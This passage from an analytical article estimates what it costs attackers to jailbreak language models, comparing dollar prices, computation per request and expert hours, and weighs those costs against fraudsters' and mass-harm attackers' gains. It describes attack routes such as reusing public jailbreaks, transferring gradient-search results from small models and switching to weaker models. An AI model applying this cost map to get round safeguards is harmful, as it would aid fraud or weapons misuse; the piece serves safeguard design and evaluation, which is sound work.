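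The test also did not check whether the answers were correct. Timm and colleagues argue that this matters little because the jailbreak tax disappears as models become more capable. But Zhu and colleagues, whom they cite for this claim, measured a 40% loss on long tasks, so a jailbreak that passed FAR.AI's test might still produce poor guidance for a complicated project.

An attacker can also avoid searching for a jailbreak by using somebody else's. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain tested.

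An attacker may split the cost of finding a jailbreak with customers. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. If a seller spent $14,200 finding a jailbreak and had 100 customers, the cost would be $142 per customer. Developers can limit this cost-sharing by blocking jailbreaks that circulate widely. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well for that reason, but found that the underlying techniques often still worked after some rewriting.

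Attackers can also move to a weaker model. They can choose whichever model costs the least to break among those good enough for the task, so a developer who raises the price of breaking one model from $14,200 to $142,000 may change nothing for an attacker who can break another for $58. For example, FAR.AI used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write its test requests and the answer key for grading. An attacker who wanted answers to those requests could have asked the same model, though nobody checked how accurate its answers were.

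A high price for breaking a strong model's defenses matters when only the strongest models can do the task. It matters less as weaker models improve, even if those defenses stay as good as they were.

### Measuring effort in computation

Prices change with the market, and a company can cut them overnight. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead count floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs. Running a model once takes about

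2 × *N* × *L* operations

where *N* is the number of parameters and *L* is the length of the text in tokens. The team added up every run of the target model, of any model that helped the attacker, and of the model that judged whether the attack had worked. This put three very different attacks on one scale.

The next table shows how much computation each attack needed, in trillions of operations per request, to succeed on half of a set of 200 harmful requests. The targets were three sizes of Qwen2.5.

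| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 2.8 times |
| Another model rewrites the request (PAIR) | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 2.5 times |
| Search guided by the model's gradients | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 20 times |

Larger models took much more compute to break with the gradient search but were only slightly more resistant to templates. Within ten steps, the templates' success rate fell from 99% of requests on the smallest model to 94% on the largest, while the gradient search's fell from 99% to 73%. An attacker who can choose will use the templates, so the twentyfold increase protects the model only against attackers who still use the gradient search.

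Much of that increase also comes from the target model's size alone. By the formula, a model with 14 times as many parameters takes 14 times as much computation to run, even if it is no harder to fool. The gradient search runs the target more than a hundred times per step, so the target's size accounts for most of the search's extra computation.

The amounts of money are also small. The gradient search took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics card for all 200 requests, or one to three minutes per request. If the card rents for $1 an hour, each request costs at most five cents. A designer can't judge a 20-fold increase in an attack's cost without knowing the original cost.

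The computation needed for an attack also varied with the kind of harm. For a small Qwen model with additional safety training, attackers using templates needed about five times as much computation to get help with harassment as with cybercrime. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that the safety training data cover some harms much better than others. A designer mainly worried about cybercrime would miss this difference by looking only at an average over all harms.

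More safety training did not always make attacks harder. Within its ten steps, the gradient search reached a 50% success rate on the version of that model with additional safety training, but not on the original. The team attributes this to the training having used attacks written in ordinary language, which look nothing like the strings the gradient search produces.

An attacker can sometimes do the compute-heavy part of the attack on a smaller model. Results from a gradient search on the smallest Qwen2.5 model worked on 15% of requests when tried on Qwen3-8B, a larger and newer model, and a longer search did not help. That rate is poor for an attacker who needs one particular answer, but it may be enough for one who would accept any of several.

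These experiments used only models with up to 8 billion parameters and did not test attacks adapted to a specific defense. In the dollar results for the much larger commercial models, though, cheap combinations of known techniques could also be enough to break the defense.

### Measuring effort in expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures how long its own specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gave these examples, and called the measure a rough one:

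| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | About 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| The same model, asked about other harms or about biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The UK AI Security Institute published its findings in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described the change from minutes to hours as a roughly 40-fold improvement, and added that every system tested was still vulnerable.

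The improvement is real, but the two times measure slightly different things. Davies said that the specialists broke the first model with a public attack they already knew. The 10 minutes therefore exclude the time it took to invent that attack, while the seven hours include the search for one that worked on the newer model. Some of the 40-fold difference comes from the developer blocking a known attack, which helps more against people who copy jailbreaks than against people who invent them.

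Davies attributed the improvement to developers' investment in measures such as separate classifiers and additional training against jailbreaks, rather than to smarter models. In data from a competition held with Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly more robust, and differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the differences in robustness. The gap between 10 minutes and five hours on a single model also supports his explanation, since the model is equally capable in both cases. So does FAR.AI's finding that the expert-guided combinations included 10 universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but that the newer version did no better in the other four domains.

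At an assumed $200 an hour, seven hours of expert work cost $1,400, a tenth of FAR.AI's bound for the strongest models. The comparison is rough because the two figures concern different models and safeguards have improved since 2025. Still, the institute's specialists adapt their attacks to the target, which FAR.AI's random search did not do, so a skilled attacker could well spend less than the bound.

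### Comparing the price with the gain

In the profit formula, the search for a reusable jailbreak is a one-time part of *C*. If the search costs *S*, each use brings an additional gain *g*, and the jailbreak works *n* times before the developer blocks it, the search is worthwhile when

*n* × *g* > *S*

Suppose a fraudster gains $5 (an invented figure) each time they use a jailbreak and expects to use it 1,000 times. The jailbreak is worth $5,000, so the fraudster would pay $278 to find it but not $14,200. The developer could make the $278 jailbreak unprofitable by blocking it within 55 uses, which may be easier than making it 18 times as expensive to find.

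The fraudster may also be able to use a weaker model, however. Suppose that model costs $58 to break and brings in $4 per use, for a total profit of $3,942. The fraudster will switch to it once breaking the stronger model costs more than $1,058. The stronger model's developer will see less fraud, but the victims of fraud will be hardly better off.

The same comparison fails for an attacker who wants to kill large numbers of people. This attacker has no *g* in dollars to compare with the price. The price only has to fit their budget, and $14,200 is less than the price of many used cars. They also need the jailbreak for only one project, so blocking it after a few hundred uses may be too late.

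How much a higher price helps also depends on how much harm the remaining attackers can do. Deterring 990 of 1,000 fraudsters prevents most of the fraud, but if the same price deters 990 of 1,000 people who want to release a pathogen, the other ten could still cause a catastrophe. For that kind of harm, a designer has to plan for the attacker with the most money and skill.

Dollars may be the wrong unit for that attacker. Expert hours better measure the difficulty for someone who has money but can't easily hire a specialist for such a purpose, and queries better measure the risk of exposure. At FAR.AI's bound, a random search would go through 333 candidates, and testing each on eight requests would require sending the developer almost 2,700 requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. A fraudster caught by the developer loses an account worth a few cents, but someone planning a mass killing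 could go to prison, so the chance that the developer notices and reports the search may deter them more than the bill.
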